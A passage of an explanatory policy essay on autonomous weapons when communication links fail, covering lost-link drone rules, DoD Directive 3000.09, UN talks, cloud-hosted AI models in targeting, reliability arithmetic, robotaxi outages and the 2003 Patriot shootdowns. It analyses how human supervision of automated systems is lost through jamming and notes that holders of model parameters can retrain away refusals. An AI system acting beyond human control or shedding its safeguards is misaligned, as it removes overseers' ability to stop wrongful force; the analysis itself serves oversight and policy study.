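Two things could weaken this side of the argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, needs much less communication than ordinary training. Machines can make the attempts with a copy of the model that is a few versions old, and Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's next model, used more than 800 machines this way. The gap to the leading models may also be the wrong measure. If a government worries about a particular dangerous ability, the relevant measure is how much computing that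 ability takes, and better methods keep lowering that amount. Dispersed training could reach it while still far behind the leading models.

### Where the likeness to weapons ends

A training site between exchanges is in some ways like a drone that has lost its link, because both carry on from their last instructions while their information gets older. But the site adjusts parameters to reduce a fixed measure of error that its developers chose, and losing the link gives it no new decisions to make. A drone that searches for its own targets has to judge things its operators never saw.

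Mistakes in training are also usually easy to undo. The coordinator can reject a bad update before it affects anyone else, and if one gets through, the developers can return to a saved copy of the model. Google's system also keeps logs that let engineers replay a run exactly. Discarding one round of Covenant-72B's training would have wasted about 20 minutes on 160 chips. Restoring a saved copy cannot undo the harm when a drone hits the wrong van or a rescue driver follows an old map onto a bridge that is no longer there.

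The exception is a fault that nobody notices before the model is released. Anyone can download Covenant-72B's parameters for free, and its developers can correct only their own copy.

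## How people keep control over a thin or broken link

Nobody can undo an attack, so anyone who wants to control a weapon has to do so before it strikes, when the link may already be slow or gone.

### One picture every four seconds

Approving a target takes very little data. In the 2010s, DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme aimed to let one commander supervise a group of uncrewed aircraft despite jamming. Its planners allowed 50 kbit/s for the link to the commander, about a third of what the jammed channel in the earlier example could carry. That is enough to send a 25-kilobyte picture every four seconds. The commander's reply, even with a code to prove it is genuine, might take only 100 bytes, which a link of the same speed carries in 16 milliseconds.

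At one bit per pixel, 25 kilobytes holds 200,000 pixels, for example 500 by 400. If the picture shows a strip of ground 100 metres wide, each pixel covers 20 centimetres. An eight-metre lorry is then 40 pixels long, and a church is easy to recognise. (The airmen in Pietrucha's story had twelve seconds left when their picture sharpened, so they would have received about three such pictures.)

A person seen from above is only two or three pixels wide at that scale. If the camera zooms in until the picture covers 25 metres, the person is about ten pixels wide. A metre-long rifle is then 20 pixels long but only about one pixel wide, so compression may well blur it away. The closer view also leaves out the school across the road. The commander can ask for one wide view and one close view, which takes eight seconds.

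Still pictures also hide movement. A lorry doing 60 kilometres an hour travels 67 metres between pictures, and it is even harder to tell whether a man is picking up a weapon or putting it down to surrender. If six aircraft share the link, each can send a picture only every 24 seconds. A link like CODE's therefore suits decisions about bridges, ships and parked launchers much better than decisions about people. The operator also doesn't see the scenes that the onboard software leaves out.

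### When no answer comes

Suppose two drones each send their operator a picture of a target. One attacks only if the operator approves, and the other attacks after 30 seconds unless the operator objects. While the link works, an operator who answers within 30 seconds can stop either drone. If an enemy jams the link, the drone that needs approval does not attack, and the other does.

The Air Force requires a human to approve every weapon release by a CCA. Other parts of the US military may move towards letting a system act unless a human objects. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official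 told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, so the shift concerns future systems. Monitoring requires a working link, so a military that adopts such systems also has to decide what they do when the link fails. If they carry on, an enemy can remove human supervision by jamming the link.

### Deciding before take-off

Commanders can make some of the decision in advance by limiting where a weapon may attack, how long it may do so, and what kind of target it may hit. These limits still apply when the link fails, and they reduce mistakes without any change to the software. Suppose an area has five civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and a drone's software mistakes one in 200 of them for a military target. A search of four square kilometres would cover 20 civilian vehicles and produce 0.1 mistakes on average. A search of 100 square kilometres would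 cover 500 and produce 2.5.

A time limit also helps, because more civilians drive through an area the longer a drone stays there. The type of target matters at least as much, because far more civilian objects look like an army van than like a warship or an air-defence radar.

A person can also approve one particular target. Approval to attack a bridge stays valid for a long time. But a missile launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 10 kilometres away after 15 minutes, anywhere in an area of 314 square kilometres. If a drone searches that area and attacks the first launcher it finds, the person has in effect approved a category of target. Approvals for targets that can move therefore need an expiry time, usually a short one.

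Lost-link behaviour (what a drone does when its connection fails) also has to suit the stage of the flight. Before anyone has approved a target, the drone can go home. After approval, it may have good reason to continue. In the last seconds, breaking off could be more dangerous than continuing if the drone would then come down in a street. A munition that can't land needs a place to crash harmlessly.

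Someone also has to choose how long a drone must go without a signal before it treats the link as lost. A one-second limit makes drones turn back whenever they pass behind a hill, while a ten-minute limit lets a drone flying at 25 metres a second cover 15 kilometres without supervision.

Advance limits only cover what the commander foresaw. If refugees walk into the approved area after the link fails, nobody can tell the drone.

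### Permissions that shrink

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a more gradual approach in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. The weapon's software would hold separate permissions, for instance to navigate, track, propose a target or attack it. Each would depend on specified evidence, such as healthy sensors, a reliable position or a steady track. If that evidence failed, the weapon would immediately lose the permissions that depend on it.

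Oktenli is mainly concerned with how weapons regain their permissions. If one clean position update or a brief reconnection restores them all, an enemy can influence when the weapon may attack by switching a jammer on and off. Oktenli therefore wants weapons to lose permissions at once but regain them slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for a while, independent sensors agree, or an operator confirms. This principle is called hysteresis. A thermostat uses it when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching around 20. A restored permission would apply only to the track, position and software version that justified it, and testers would try to trick the recovery rule as well as the target recognition.

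Oktenli raises the objection that if jamming disarms a weapon, the enemy will jam all the time to create a sanctuary. Slow recovery lets the enemy do this with less jamming. If a weapon needs 30 seconds of clean signal before it may attack again, a one-second pulse every 25 seconds keeps it disarmed indefinitely, although the jammer is off 96 percent of the time. Oktenli also notes that intermittent jamming can be harder to locate than continuous jamming.

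Oktenli replies that letting a jammed weapon keep full permission to attack doesn't defeat the jamming, because the weapon would attack with less certainty. Oktenli thinks it is better to plan useful tasks for it during jamming, such as continuing to follow the target, repositioning, relaying data or returning. Some kinds of target could remain eligible for attack if several independent onboard sensors agree.

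This works well when jamming, smoke or decoys have confused the weapon's own sensors. It works less well when only the link has failed, because a drone with a clear view of a tank has the same evidence as before. But the drone has lost contact with a person who may have information it lacks or may have changed their mind. That loss matters little when the target is a tank column in open country but a great deal when it is a van in a town, so Oktenli wants different recovery rules for different weapons and missions. If a weapon may still attack targets that it found itself, it has onboard authority over force, so the proposal narrows that authority without removing it.

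### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Oktenli thinks the idea fits existing US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban any weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them.

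The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the new version. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012.

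A drone that awaits approval while it is connected but selects targets when cut off has both kinds of mode. The directive covers this case. Weapons with both modes need senior review, and semi-autonomous weapons escape it only if they have no autonomous mode at all. In practice it sorts weapons roughly like this:

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone that a pilot steers by hand over a cable | Outside the directive | No |
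| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot chose before the link failed | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition that searches an area for any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that awaits approval while connected and selects targets when cut off | Autonomous, because one of its modes is | Yes |
| Gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, while the crew can stop it | Autonomous but operator-supervised | No |

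Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on tactics as well as hardware. A missile that locks on after launch qualifies if its users make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile is much harder to call semi-autonomous if they send it to search a whole district.

The exemption for defensive weapons is harder to apply when a link fails. It covers only "operator-supervised" weapons, which must be designed so that operators can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails. The directive's list of causes of failure includes degraded communications and jamming, as did the 2012 version quoted by the Federation of American Scientists at the time. Together, these definitions imply that a weapon doesn't qualify if it keeps attacking under jamming while nobody can stop it. The words about failure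 would weaken a Pentagon lawyer's argument that the weapon only has to be designed for supervision and that a jammer doesn't change the design. Designers could solve the problem by adding an independent second link or by making the weapon stop when it loses contact.

This matters more now than it did in 2012. As Scharre points out, the old exemption required people to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also exempts supervised weapons that defend a base from elsewhere or defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Nobody is aboard an uncrewed ship to shut the weapon down by hand, so supervision depends entirely on the link.

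The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within a period and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Scharre reads this as ruling out weapons with no limits on time and area. A weapon that can't finish within its limits has to stop if the link is down. But within those limits, an approved autonomous weapon may keep attacking without any contact.

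### How far the review can be trusted

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch notes that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed one, and that in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre observes that any one of the officials involved can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording named them jointly. A legislative proposal summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver and to give the waiver's rationale and expected duration. That would be useful, but a weapon could be in combat well before Congress received the notice.

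Before fielding, the reviewers must also check that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, not all of them weapons. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, though the sample was small and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon office that teaches staff its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. Munitions that destroy themselves are particularly hard to monitor because their recordings are destroyed too, so if the link fails on the way to the target, nobody can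 find out what the weapon's sensors recorded.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator in the loop, and its review process exists largely to approve weapons that can act without one. Yet according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said in 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The statement is defensible if it only means that a person activates the weapon, but that definition would also cover Russia's V2U.

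### The sentence about lost communications

The 2012 directive explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon did not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such sentence.

The old rule was most likely deleted because the new wording made it redundant. It was not an absolute ban, because a weapon that fell outside it could still go to senior review. Under the new text, a weapon that selects targets when cut off has an autonomous mode, so it also goes to senior review. Scharre, who commented only on the most significant changes, doesn't mention the deletion. Neither does Human Rights Watch, although it objects to the loss of a phrase about "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw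 the revision, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense.

The old sentence was still useful, because an engineer could read it, switch off a drone's link and see whether the drone complied. Reaching the same conclusion now takes several definitions and some argument, and a programme office under pressure to deliver may not reach it.

### An overdue update

The next version could change much more. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report that relays The Washington Post, says that no new version was public at the end of September. The 2023 text still appears to be the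 latest public version.

The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under a literal reading of that definition, a weapon stops being controllable when its link fails, because nobody can then monitor or correct it. The Pentagon could avoid that conclusion by counting as control the limits people set before launch, or a weapon's ability to abort its own attack. Whether the new directive counts these as control may matter more for jammed weapons than any of its wording on human judgment.

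In March, Human Rights Watch warned that a Pentagon AI memo from January had apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise judgment.

### The talks in Geneva

The US position at the United Nations suggests what the administration wants. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years. Their draft text in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that select and engage targets without human intervention, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. The United States and Russia opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough.

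At the last expert session, in early September, the US and Russia pushed for changes during about 15 hours of closed talks. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, also based on The Washington Post, reports that negotiators removed requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably, that users take ethics into account, and that a person check certain targets identified by AI before an attack.

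Of these, the deleted check matters most when the link is broken. No person can check a target that a weapon finds while out of contact, so the provision would have ruled out weapons that choose for themselves after losing the link, for the targets it covered. Deleting predictability also weakens control, because a commander who sets limits in advance relies on the weapon to keep to them.

Other countries are moving the opposite way. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported after the session that a record number of states supported negotiations on binding rules. At the convention's review conference in November, its 128 members compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, because some governments rejected the word "negotiate" (*No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028. The U.S. Wanted Slower Talks*, from Banner and Backbone, a newsletter that summarises press coverage). The United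 States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument. Decisions under the convention need every member's agreement, so any member can block a strict text or insist that it carry no legal force.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. It warned in September that their unconstrained development and use pose "serious legal, ethical and humanitarian challenges", according to The Express Tribune (2026). Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene in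 time.

Of these recommendations, the limits on targets, time and area keep working when the link is jammed, but supervision and timely intervention don't. If a treaty required both, weapons would have to stop attacking when they lost contact, unless someone nearby could intervene. If it required only the limits, it would allow a disconnected weapon to search a small patch of sea for warships but not a town for fighters. Governments that care about jamming could probably accept the second version more easily, and it would still exclude much of what worries the ICRC most. Limiting the area would not address the more fundamental objection of Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, to letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions.

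### What counts as the weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, written in response to the June memorandum, argues that officials tend to apply the directive's test to the drone or the missile and overlook command software, which can also combine sensor feeds, assign targets and decide when to strike. CSIS wants the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it runs inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

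CSIS makes a good point that two systems can together be autonomous in the directive's sense even if neither is alone. If a program sends coordinates to a drone that flies wherever it is told, with no person in between, the program selects the target and the drone strikes it. Reviewing only the drone would miss the target selection.

But CSIS goes on to say that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That is far broader than its own definition, and could take in software that schedules fuel deliveries. If senior officials had to review all of that, they would have less time for weapons that choose targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update to the existing definitions, while agreeing that people can't settle on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's narrower wording might well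 count as one. (CSIS isn't trying to slow the Pentagon down. It wants the military to start experimenting with autonomy now.)

### Cloud and edge

In early 2026, AI companies disagreed about whether keeping models in the cloud keeps them out of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for such weapons or for mass surveillance, and the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. OpenAI argued that its cloud-only contract kept its models out of these weapons, while Anthropic reportedly thought the boundary between cloud and edge was more gradual.

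OpenAI's argument fails for a weapon that receives its target before the link goes down. A model in a data centre could analyse the images, select a vehicle and send its position and description in a 100-byte message. A drone with a simple tracker then needs no further contact. If nobody approves the choice of target, the cloud model and the drone together form an autonomous weapon by CSIS's definition, even though the large model runs only in the data centre.

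Large models already influence which targets a military attacks. Fakti.bg relays The Washington Post's report that the US military used Anthropic's AI to find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. This shows that a model can greatly influence an air campaign without running on any weapon, though it doesn't show that the model chose any target without a person's approval. A cloud model could also label the images used to train a small onboard detector, which would then apply some of the large model's judgments, including its mistakes, where no link reaches.

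A cloud-only contract therefore needs other terms to exclude autonomous weapons. OpenAI's published language bars its models from independently directing such weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment rather than human control, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass review. Unless another rule requires human control, the clause may exclude very little. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy.

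### What a developer loses offline

Keeping a model in the cloud gives its developer practical safeguards. Depending on the contract and the network's classification level, the developer can check requests for misuse, filter out some of them, fix faults, and suspend a customer. The developer also keeps the model's parameters private.

Most of this disappears when the model runs on a disconnected drone. The developer can't see the requests the model receives, and can't correct a fault until someone reloads the software. The developer could supply a filter with the model, but the filter would take up scarce memory and power, and whoever controls the computer could remove it. Anyone who holds the parameters can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses certain requests. If the drone comes down in enemy territory, the enemy may be able to do the same.

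The developer can still rely on its work before delivery, mainly training and testing, and on its contract. But the contract is hard to enforce when the only record of a violation may have been on a drone that blew itself up.

The June memorandum also takes away some of the cloud's advantages. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off military software during a battle, but the same clause prevents a developer from withdrawing a model after finding a dangerous fault unless officials agree.

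A developer that accepts those terms gives up the ability to shut off its model, even when the model runs in the cloud. It may still be able to monitor how the military uses the model. A drone also can't consult a data centre while its link is down, so keeping the parameters there protects against autonomous weapons that use the model without a link. But a military that expects heavy jamming has a strong reason to ask for a copy of the parameters.

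## Whether onboard autonomy makes systems more reliable

A drone that can keep operating without its communications link will complete more missions than one that has to return to base, but it may also attack the wrong people more often. A military that counts only completed missions will miss any increase in mistaken attacks.

### Completed missions and wrongful attacks

Let a be the share of the time that the link works, h the success rate under human control, and m the machine's success rate on its own. For simplicity, suppose the link either works for a whole mission or fails for all of it. A drone that needs remote control succeeds in a share a·h of its missions. A hybrid drone, which switches to its own software when the link fails, succeeds in a larger share:

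a·h + (1 − a)·m

If a = 0.5, h = 0.8 and m = 0.5, remote control succeeds 40 percent of the time and the hybrid 65 percent. Now suppose that wrongful attacks happen on 1 percent of missions under human control and on 5 percent when the machine is alone. They rise from 0.5 percent of all missions to 3 percent. (All the numbers in this model are illustrative.)

Over 1,000 missions, the hybrid succeeds 250 more times than remote control and makes 25 more wrongful attacks, or one for every ten extra successes. Remote control makes one wrongful attack for every 80 successes. A military could also reach the hybrid's 650 successes by flying 1,625 missions under remote control, with about 8 wrongful attacks instead of 30. But that takes more drones, pilots and time, and some targets can be attacked only briefly.

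If better software cut the machine's wrongful attacks to 0.5 percent of its missions, half the human rate, the hybrid's total would still be higher, at 0.75 percent compared with 0.5 percent for remote control, because it would attack more often. But it would make slightly fewer wrongful attacks per success than remote control.

An enemy can lower a on purpose:

| Link works | Control | Successes | Wrongful attacks |
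|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | Remote only | 40% | 0.5% |
| 50% of the time | Hybrid | 65% | 3.0% |
| 10% of the time | Remote only | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% of the time | Hybrid | 53% | 4.6% |

Heavy jamming makes the remote-controlled drone nearly useless and nearly harmless. The hybrid stays useful but makes more mistakes.

The enemy also chooses when the machine must operate alone, and will probably jam the link where it has placed its best decoys. Suppose that the machine's success rate there, m, drops to 0.2 and its rate of wrongful attacks doubles to 10 percent. If the link works half the time, the hybrid then succeeds on only 50 percent of missions and makes wrongful attacks on 5.5 percent. A success rate measured on a quiet test range therefore should not be used for m.

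### How the software goes wrong

More training data can help onboard software cope with unfamiliar conditions, but Steckler describes a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one problem creates others. When developers trained driverless cars on data from crashes, the cars swerved so aggressively to avoid danger that they crashed more. Uncrewed ships still detect whales and dolphins less well than people do, because they have so little data on these animals to train on.

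Decoys mostly reduce the number of completed missions. An attacker who strikes an inflatable tank, or a real one already destroyed, loses a drone but needn't hurt anyone. Spoofing, or sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, can be more dangerous. If a commander confines a drone to an area two kilometres across, and false satellite-navigation signals shift its estimated position by three kilometres, the drone can attack outside the area while its software still places it inside. Checking the satellite position against a stored map or the drone's own motion sensors would catch a sudden jump of that size, but might miss a slow drift.

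Software also goes out of date. A munition may sit in a warehouse for two years while the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. An update can account for those changes but may introduce new faults. Steckler notes that THAAD, an American missile-defence system, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. A military therefore often has to choose between old, thoroughly tested software and newer, less tested software.

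Ukraine strongly favours speed and has cut testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it." This approach is reasonable when somebody notices the failure and it wastes only a cheap drone.

If the link is down, a drone may circle the wrong village unnoticed, and the unit may launch ten more with the same fault.

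### One flaw in a thousand vehicles

If 1,000 vehicles each have an independent 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, about 10 will fail, and almost never more than 20. Suppose instead that all 1,000 run the same software, with a flaw that makes every vehicle fail in conditions that occur one day in 100. Then none fail on 99 of those days, and all 1,000 fail on the other. The average is 10 failures a day in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

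Shared flaws also make spares less useful. If each drone has a 50 percent chance of success, three independent drones give an 87.5 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If a shared flaw makes all three succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50 percent. The same problem affects three computers that vote on an answer. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

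A military can reduce this risk by mixing software from several suppliers, which the Air Force's interchangeable mission software should make easier. But software from different suppliers may have the same blind spots if it was trained on the same images. People share mistakes too, especially if they had the same training. With shared software, though, a single correction can repair every vehicle that can receive it.

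### Robotaxis that waited for help

Vehicles that depend on remote help can also fail together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

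Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, reports that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary traffic. In over 96 percent of the stops, the car then drove on by itself. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

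Waymo says that requests began to overwhelm its staff at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended the service at about 5:55. But The Voice of San Francisco reports that the head of the city's emergency department said trouble began almost immediately, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Waymo told the city that it has about 70 remote assistants. Suppose that 70 assistants serve 800 cars and spend a minute on each request, so they can answer 70 requests a minute. If each car needs help once every 20 minutes of driving, about 40 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can easily keep up. If each car needs help every five minutes, the queue grows until about 450 cars are standing still. The remaining 350 cars then make about 70 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing, but each request takes more than six minutes to resolve, including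 the wait.

Waymo said the shortage was of people rather than bandwidth. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, who called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service sooner. In the model above, *a* should therefore be the share of time when the link works and someone is free to answer.

Waymo responded by letting the cars decide more by themselves. It can now mark an area as having a power outage, so that cars there ask staff for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue of requests, but Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution. If staff sometimes told a car to wait, fewer checks could reduce stalling but also let more cars enter a junction when they shouldn't. Judging the change would require knowing how often staff refused confirmation.

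A second failure, in Wuhan, China, probably began with the technology. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that Baidu's robotaxis began stopping in the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. There were minor collisions but no injuries. At least 100 cars stopped, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but heavy traffic made some passengers afraid to get out, and local media reported that some were stuck for nearly two hours. FintecDaily reports that one passenger reached customer service within seconds by pressing the car's emergency button. Another said the system cut off every attempt and it took more than 20 phone calls to get an answer, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

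Baidu had over 1,000 robotaxis in Wuhan. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of stalling that evening, about ten would have stopped, so a hundred stopping together almost certainly had a common cause. A July 2026 commentary on ifeng says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed their "minimum-risk" routine of stopping where they were. The passenger who got through quickly was also told there was a network fault. But The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily said in September that Baidu still hadn't explained it.

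China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles in April and resumed issuing them after a safety review ended in late June. According to the ifeng commentary, a draft national standard would require cars to use their own systems to respond sensibly when communications or remote help fail. That would be a good rule whatever happened in Wuhan, because stopping in an expressway lane is dangerous.

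The cars stranded in San Francisco and Wuhan are good evidence for onboard control, since a car that loses contact should at least be able to get out of the way. They provide little support for letting a drone decide on its own to use force, because a drone that loses contact can get out of the way by flying home without attacking.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The model assumes that a person is really in control while the link works. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew, although the batteries' operators were at their consoles.

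In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains what happened. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which the Patriot's software mistook for a missile homing in on the Patriot's radar. According to The Register (2004), a British inquiry found several causes, including the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe identification system and the Patriot's broad criteria for recognising such missiles.

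Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could check again before the system fired. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so they fired once the launchers were ready. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist and found a US Navy F-18. The safeguard failed because the officer didn't know or had forgotten what mode the batteries were in.

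Defense Science Board (2005) counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the campaign and nine ballistic missiles that the Patriots engaged. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only one per 20,500 flights, but they were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a tiny error rate means that a large share of the shots are mistakes. A drone searching a town for a few military vehicles among thousands of civilian ones faces the same problem.

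The board found that operators had been trained to trust the software, and recommended giving them more control. Hawley goes further and doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems, because staying alert through long periods when nothing happens is so hard. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. If supervisors in the model catch only one in five of the machine's wrongful attacks, the rate of wrongful attacks with a working link is 4 percent instead of 1, and the hybrid's overall rate rises from 3 to 4.5 percent.

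Poor communications contributed too. The board described a Patriot battery as "very much alone" on the battlefield, with weak connections to other air-defence systems and sometimes to its own battalion headquarters. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing urged "robust communications" and manual operation, and advised against "autonomous fire units". In air defence, that phrase usually means units fighting without contact with headquarters, so the advice probably concerned communication links as well as software.

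The case for automation was still strong against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Army erred by using a mode suited to heavy missile attacks when many friendly aircraft were flying.

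### What tests can establish

Testing can reveal faults and measure how often a system fails under specified conditions. If a drone completes 300 independent trials without a wrongful attack, its true error rate is probably below 1 percent, because a drone with a 1 percent rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean trials, and showing one below the Patriot's rate of one mistake per 20,500 friendly flights would take about 60,000.

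Those trials also have to resemble wartime conditions. Three hundred flights over the same desert, with the same decoys and no jamming, are repetitions of one test. The Pentagon's central testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), calls in *Test and Evaluation Resources* for more equipment that imitates enemy jamming of satellite navigation and data links, realistic camouflage and decoys, and test ranges where several uncrewed systems can operate together.

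Simulations can provide far more trials than flights, and the office wants better simulations for autonomous systems. But it warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than testers can build and validate detailed models of those weapons. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two validated threat models available for operational tests.

A tester can find out quite cheaply whether a drone obeys its rules when the link fails. The tester cuts the link before anyone approves a target, just after approval, and during the final approach, and records what the drone does. Briefly restoring the link shows whether the drone too easily regains permission to attack, which is the weakness that shrinking permissions are meant to address. These tests can't show that the drone recognises targets well in an unfamiliar town, but they would catch a programming error that leaves it armed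 when it should go home.

Steckler cites Switchblade, an American attack drone, as an example of testing that was too limited. The drone was unprepared for the electronic warfare in Ukraine and performed poorly. Its earlier results may still have been accurate, since it might have worked well without jamming.

Good tests improve reliability only if people act on the results. The Patriot's friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and Hawley says some operational tests had produced similar incidents. In 1992, he had written a paper warning about automated air defence.

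### The missions that leave no record

Records from real missions could fill some of the gaps, but the missions on which a drone was alone are the hardest to learn from, because its recordings are usually lost if it destroys itself or crashes in enemy territory. (Investigators learned what they know about Russia's V2U partly from wreckage, which is a poor way to study one's own weapons.)

The recordings that do come back can also understate the error rate, because a serious error, such as flying into a building, can destroy the drone along with its recording. Suppose 100 drones lose their links and 60 return, three of which made a serious error. The error rate appears to be 5 percent. If ten of the 40 lost drones also made serious errors, the true rate is 13 percent.

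A second drone could watch the first and bring its own recordings home, and a tougher recorder might survive a crash. Both options add expense and weight, and the enemy might find the recorder first. Even a drone that survives may have saved too little data. Steckler cites a Navy official who said the service captures only "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produce, and a ship has much more room for storage than a small drone.

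Investigators also need to know what was actually there. A drone's log may record that its software detected a military lorry with 95 percent confidence, but only another source can show that it was a bread van. After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators had access to the launchers and their crews, yet the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Even on test ranges, DOT&E wants better tools for reconstructing events, including receivers that record all the radio signals present.

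### Fewer people to check

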